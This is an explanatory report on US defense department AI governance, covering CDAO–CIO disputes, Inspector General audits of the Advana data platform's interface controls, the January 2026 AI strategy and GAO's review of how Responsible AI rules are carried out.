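The CDAO and the CIO also disagreed about the boundary between their jobs. Hicks had made the CDAO responsible for creating "digital infrastructure" to support AI, while the CIO is responsible for all the department's information systems. The two offices understood "infrastructure" differently, especially for cloud systems that include AI, and both worried that their duties overlapped. If a service needs computing power for an AI project, for example, both offices could claim control of the decision or the budget.

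The CIO and the CDAO settled part of the problem themselves. In March 2024 the CIO handed the CDAO two existing instructions on data sharing, which both offices agreed were a better fit for the CDAO's work. They also began building a database of AI spending, which could supply the cost figures missing from the JAIC's inventory. The CDAO had no charter, but its working group on the AI strategy still drew people from 44 organizations to its meetings that spring.

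The CDAO made a similar point in its reply about the plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy. The IG had said that the plan was overdue and still a draft, and that without it the CDAO might be unable to manage the strategy. The CDAO answered that it was already following the guidance and that the signed strategy gave it all the authority it needed. It conceded that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but asked the IG to blame the department's "organizationally siloed structure" instead.

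The IG refused, saying it had no evidence for that explanation. Its own explanation was not much better supported, since the IG showed that the missing documents had confused officials about their duties but named no AI project that had stalled as a result. The argument over the plan ended when the CDAO supplied a final version and the IG closed that recommendation. The IG kept open the other recommendation, which asked the CDAO to finish the charter and the instruction and deal with the outdated documents.

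The CDAO issued its charter in November 2024, the same month the IG published its evaluation. The department wrote the charter for an office that reported to the Deputy Secretary, but that arrangement lasted only nine more months. When Deputy Secretary Feinberg moved the CDAO in August 2025, he said he wanted to unify the department's AI strategy and development. The Congressional Research Service (2025) called the move "an effective demotion". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering then had to update the charter.

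A companion document, the "capstone" directive, is supposed to set out what the services and other organizations must do when they work together on AI. The only recommendation still open from GAO's March 2022 report is on this subject. In September 2024 officials expected the capstone to follow soon after the charter, but a year later they had not published it. In August 2026 they told GAO they were still coordinating both documents and expected to finish by April 2027.

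That would be almost five years after the charter's original deadline and only two months before the CDAO's team must complete its framework for assessing AI models. The team will therefore do most of its work before the department has settled the CDAO's new relationship with the services. The complaint about unclear responsibility is well founded here, because the department agreed in 2022 that it needed to define these roles. The delay was caused by slow drafting up to 2024 and by a reorganization that made the finished charter out of date.

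The DoW Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a June 29 memo, opened a check on unfinished recommendations from five reports, including the 2024 evaluation. (DoW stands for Department of War, a secondary title the department has used since September 2025.) The IG dropped a separate review of AI acquisition, which it had only said it would consider. GAO's 2026 study of AI purchases covered some of the same topics, but only for a handful of the department's contracts.

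### What went wrong in Advana

Advana collects data from 437 systems belonging to at least 55 military and federal organizations, and gives staff tools, including AI, to analyze it. An error in one of those systems, or in the transfer, can therefore end up in an analysis done elsewhere. Interface controls are checks meant to catch transfer errors.

Suppose a supply depot sends Advana a nightly file listing 10,000 spare parts. One night only 9,000 lines arrive, and some quantities contain letters. A good interface control would detect the missing lines, reject the faulty quantities and alert the depot. Without it, a planner might see a shortage that does not exist and order parts the depot already has.

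The DoW Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) tested 20 security controls from a federal standard that the department must follow. The audit excluded 50 financial systems, which accounting firms already audit, and covered the other 387. Auditors tested most of the controls across the whole platform and four of them on a sample of three systems.

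Advana met 15 of the 20 controls, but ten of those only require an organization to have policies and procedures. It failed the five controls on managing accounts, agreements between systems, checking incoming data, reporting errors and handling information.

The CDAO had no data sharing agreement for 78 of the 387 systems, or 20 percent. These agreements set out what data a system will send, how both sides will protect it and who must fix errors. One of the three sampled systems had been connected since November 2021 but got its agreement only in October 2024, during the audit.

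Auditors also checked the access forms for 29 "privileged" users, who can change the settings of a connection or affect how Advana processes data. They found faults in 26. Twenty-three forms lacked a required signature, and five supported only ordinary access. Fourteen were for contractors whose access dates had passed, one of them in May 2019. The auditors did not test whether those contractors had received extensions, so the faults show poor records but do not prove that all 26 users had improper access.

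The CDAO had platform-wide checks on the accuracy and completeness of incoming financial data, but not of non-financial data. It also relied on the owners of source systems to sign up for error alerts, but had not told them about the online instructions for doing so. At least one sampled system was not receiving alerts.

The audit does not establish how much of Advana's data is wrong, because the auditors did not check the data. Staff for senior leaders could give only a few examples of leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data. One example concerned munitions and how long it would take to refill stocks, where a mistake could be serious.

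### Who is responsible for the data?

The Deputy Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responded to the audit on the CDAO's behalf. The IG made 12 recommendations and classed ten as unresolved. The CDAO said it agreed with five of those ten, at least in principle, but the IG found the actions it offered incomplete or unclear. The two resolved recommendations covered processing access forms and regularly reviewing ordinary accounts.

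The CDAO mainly argued that the IG had misunderstood Advana. It described the platform as a set of tools that people across the department use to connect to and analyze data, not a store of data that the CDAO has checked. More than 10,000 users can manage connections. In the CDAO's view, the users who build a connection should check the data that comes through it, with advice from the people who run the source system. Unlike the CDAO, they know what a plausible number of flight hours or spare parts looks like.

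This is a reasonable case against making the CDAO check every fact, but the IG had asked it only to work with system owners on checks of incoming data. The standard's examples are basic, such as checks of format, length and acceptable values. Users of all three sampled systems had built their own checks, which suggests that the CDAO's approach can work, but nobody had established whether users of the other 384 systems had done the same. The CDAO also has more influence over those systems than its reply implies, since Congress confirmed its authority over the department's data in the fiscal 2024 act.

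On the missing agreements, the CDAO said it wanted fewer of them because the department is trying to share data as freely as possible with authorized users. It would keep them only for unusual cases and remove the general requirement from its own guidance. The IG replied that this would not change the federal standard, which requires a documented agreement for each connection. The CDAO did not explain how else it would record each side's duties, as the IG had asked, though hundreds of separate agreements may well slow down sharing.

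The CDAO's best objection was that users had submitted the tested access forms four years earlier and that it had since automated the process. The IG did not address the age of the forms. If the CDAO is right, the 26 faulty forms are weak evidence of how well it handles new requests. But they were still the forms on file for people with privileged access in April 2025, so the CDAO's monthly reviews had not corrected them.

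The CDAO and the IG also disagreed about who should receive error alerts. The CDAO said that Advana already alerts the people who maintain each connection, and that they should tell the system's owner if necessary. The IG answered that the owner often has to fix the fault and should hear about it directly. Automatically alerting both would be a small change, and the CDAO gave no reason why it would be difficult.

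The IG also recommended a banner warning users that data might be inaccurate or incomplete. The CDAO rejected this but acknowledged that every major source system in the department contains such data. That supports the case for a warning, especially as the Advana website promotes Advana as a reliable source. But a banner that appears on everything would soon become easy to ignore, so a label showing which data had passed basic checks would be more informative.

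Where a control would cost too much, the IG said the CDAO could formally accept the risk and record its decision rather than put the control in place. The CDAO instead proposed telling users that many of their connections were "transitory" or "user-controlled". The IG said that its recommendation concerned the dedicated connections between Advana and its source systems. It asked the CDAO to respond again on all ten unresolved recommendations by June 8, 2026.

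## As adoption speeds up, are the rules for responsible use carried out?

The Inspector General asked the CDAO for tighter controls while the department's leaders wanted the office to move much faster. The complaint that the department adopts AI too slowly predates the CDAO. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned of a talent shortage in 2021, wanted the department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025 (Defense One, 2023). GAO noted the following year that failure to adopt AI could hinder national security.

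The department's own leaders now make the same complaint. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, argued that the department's innovation offices had overlapping responsibilities and unclear authority. Secretary Hegseth complained in January 2026 of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Most of this evidence describes obstacles, such as missing staff and slow procedures, and does not measure how far behind the department was.

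### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out a new AI strategy in a January 9 memo (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force, which means redesigning its work around current AI instead of adding AI to existing procedures. He also started seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader. In one, Swarm Forge, combat units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI. Another, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to commercial AI models.

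Hegseth attached short deadlines to much of this work.

| Time allowed | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Any organization that refuses the CDAO data | Justify the refusal to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| 30 days | Services, combatant commands and agencies | Choose at least three projects to follow the pace-setting ones |
| 60 days | All components | Submit plans for hiring and developing AI staff |
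| 90 days | CDAO | Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of AI models |
| 180 days | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Put "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services |
| Six months | Leaders of the pace-setting projects | Give a first demonstration with users |
| 30 days after a model's public release | CDAO and AI companies | Make the latest model available to the department |

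The rule on refusals lets the CDAO quickly challenge a service that withholds data, which partly makes up for the office's lower place in the hierarchy since 2025. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy, told Federal News Network that the 2025 move had made AI more prominent and freed the CDAO from running its own business office. Mapes has an obvious interest in defending the change. By then the CDAO had launched GenAI.mil but had only recently asked companies for Swarm Forge proposals.

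Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. He listed testing and certification among the areas where it should remove "blockers". The department's rules for responsible AI are mostly in memos and plans, so the board could presumably waive many of them.

### How much staff use AI

Michael said that 80,000 people in the department were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026. Rogelberg (2026) calculated in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that the June figure was about 43 percent of the department's 3.5 million personnel. In September the department's top AI official reported more than 2 million GenAI.mil users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million people were "power users", according to an update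 by senior officials that month (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

This growth is fast, though the figures come from the officials responsible for it. But a count of users does not measure the quality of their work. Michael gave the example of a yearly report to Congress, which he said staff could draft in five hours with AI instead of 200. Congress relies on such reports for oversight, so the time saved is worthwhile only if somebody still checks them carefully. The figures also do not show whether the department is getting AI into weapons any sooner, since most people can use a writing assistant long before a program office can approve a targeting system.

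### What the rules ask for

GAO examined the department's rules for responsible AI in a review published on October 14, 2026. Senators had requested the review in report language on the fiscal 2025 defense bill. The rules start with five ethical principles, adopted in February 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People must remain accountable for what a system does and try to limit unintended bias. They must also be able to audit how developers built the system, test it for a defined use, and switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

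In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary set six tenets for putting the principles into practice:

- governance, meaning bodies and procedures to oversee AI;
- warfighter trust, which depends on training, testing and real-time monitoring;
- product and acquisition, meaning attention to risk while the department designs, buys and uses a system;
- requirements validation, which means writing the principles into the formal list of what a system must do;
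- a responsible AI ecosystem, meaning cooperation with allies, companies and universities;
- workforce, meaning staff with the training to apply the principles.

The department turned the tenets into a 47-page plan in June 2022. Each component (a service, agency or command) would have a Responsible AI lead, who would report to the CDAO within a year on good examples, failures and ways to reduce risk, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). The plan contains 64 "lines of effort", or separate pieces of work. The CDAO's records still listed 29 of them as incomplete in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The total is a rough guide to progress because it gives every item equal weight, though naming a Responsible AI lead, one of the first items that components completed, is much easier than building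 a monitoring tool.

Under the plan, the CDAO writes policy and guidance and provides services such as training. The components carry out most of the plan and must find their own staff and money for it. A component with little money or interest can fall behind, and several components may each solve the same problem separately unless somebody coordinates them.

### The council and the staff

The Responsible AI Working Council, a permanent group that has existed since May 2021, is responsible for bringing them together. CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks.

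Officials from four components told GAO that during this gap they had problems that collaboration could have helped with. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Bot Mutiny's blog post on the review, describes two of these problems. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force found it hard to learn from other components while it built its own governance system.

The CDAO has had a charter since November 2024, but the council has none. Its members therefore have no agreed roles, responsibilities or meeting schedule, and GAO warned that the council could lapse again. Competing work stopped the earlier meetings, and a charter would not free up anyone's time, but it would at least make a missed meeting easier to notice.

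The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which supports the components, is also short of people. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including an AI ethicist, but the division had filled only three by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported that figure. Mapes credited the CDAO's 2025 move with letting it concentrate on delivering AI, but CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the other seven positions during the restructuring that followed.

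### Ten uses of AI

GAO surveyed ten components from June 12 to August 14, 2025, asking each about one use of AI. It chose the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Space Force, the Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

All ten components had taken at least one step on governance. Nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, but only seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. The difference matters because an oversight body offers little protection until it starts reviewing systems.

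Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. This is probably the most serious result, because developers and testers work from the requirements. If the requirements omit a way for operators to switch a system off, for example, a contractor may not build one and a tester may not check for it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026) that some projects were at an early stage, which may account for some of these answers. Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not a formal department instruction.

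Seven of the ten respondents expected someone to continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know whether anyone would. Those three systems may still be monitored, but monitoring takes money and staff, so a program that has not planned for it may struggle to add it later.

Six respondents said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not. The rules ask teams to look for risks, although NPR presented the six answers as a sign of trouble. The four teams that found none may deserve more attention, unless their systems are very simple or still at an early stage.

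Respondents also described practical difficulties. The Marine Corps could not get Responsible AI tools in its classified environment. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models, which makes the principle of traceability difficult to apply. Officials told GAO that better access to experts on the guidelines would help, and the division with seven empty positions would be an obvious source of that expertise.

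GAO cautions that these results do not apply to the department as a whole. The survey covered less than 3 percent of the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the true number of uses was probably higher. One project cannot represent all of the Army's AI work, and four out of ten respondents cannot be taken to mean 40 percent of the department's systems. GAO also finished the survey almost five months before Hegseth issued the strategy, so the answers cannot show how the push for speed has affected safeguards.

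### A new meaning for "Responsible AI"

In the 2022 plan, "Responsible AI" meant designing, building and using AI according to the ethical principles, so that people could trust it. Hegseth kept the term but changed its emphasis. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told the department to avoid models with "ideological 'tuning'" and to use models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Usage policies are the terms in which AI companies forbid certain uses of their products. In a speech that month, Hegseth dismissed models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026).

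A good argument for the change is that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions military commanders can carry out, because commanders answer to an elected government and the courts and a supplier does not. But a company may also restrict a use because it knows its model is unreliable there. If the department removes that restriction, it relies more on its own testing and monitoring. The law is also a narrower test than the 2020 principles, since a system can be legal to use but poorly tested or impossible to audit.

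Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" the strategy is meant to eliminate, but Hegseth's memo leaves the 2020 principles in place. The memo does direct the CDAO to align all existing AI policy with the new strategy, which could mean rewriting much of the 2022 plan.

Dalton, whose comments appear in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, called the 90-day deadline unrealistic for something as difficult as benchmarks for objectivity. Dalton also feared that a contractor could use intelligence data for "any lawful purpose" after the CDAO had overruled the agency that owned the data, leaving nobody clearly responsible for misuse. This may overstate the danger, because the memo applies the phrase to contracts for AI services and does not discuss contractors' rights to data. The question of who is responsible for misuse still needs an answer whenever the CDAO releases data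 against its owner's wishes.

President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" of US citizens. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts this with the administration's earlier directives, which had no such restriction. The practical change for the department may be small, because "any lawful use" already excluded unlawful surveillance. The memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy.

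### Speed or trust

Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous because an adversary with faster AI could win a war. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. Graham reported that in September the department's AI chief similarly described a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

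GAO does not dispute the need for speed, and argues that responsible development lets troops adopt AI "quickly and confidently". The department reasoned the same way in 2022, when it expected trust to overcome hesitation. Some evidence from outside the military supports this. Rogelberg cites research by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that lists low public trust among the causes of slow AI adoption in federal agencies. A survey by the software company WalkMe found that only 9 percent of workers trusted AI with complex tasks.

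GenAI.mil doesn't fit GAO's argument well, because its use soared while the Responsible AI Division was mostly unstaffed. But a mistake in a draft memo usually does little harm, and staff can correct it. An operator deciding whether to rely on a target recognition system has much more reason to ask how well it works. GAO did not measure whether better safeguards had sped up any project, and Hegseth did not estimate how much time they add.

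The strategy's measures favor speed. Hegseth told the CDAO to track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on use and impact. A system that often failed should eventually score badly on impact, but no measure would reward a team for finding a serious fault before deployment, when it is cheapest to fix.

### What GAO recommended

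GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter defining its roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and that it address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by October 22, but only eight days had passed since publication. The staffing recommendation will be harder to fulfill because CDAO officials had already told GAO that they did not expect to hire.

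GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out older recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The department had agreed to all of them, at least in part, but a law would require it to act on them.
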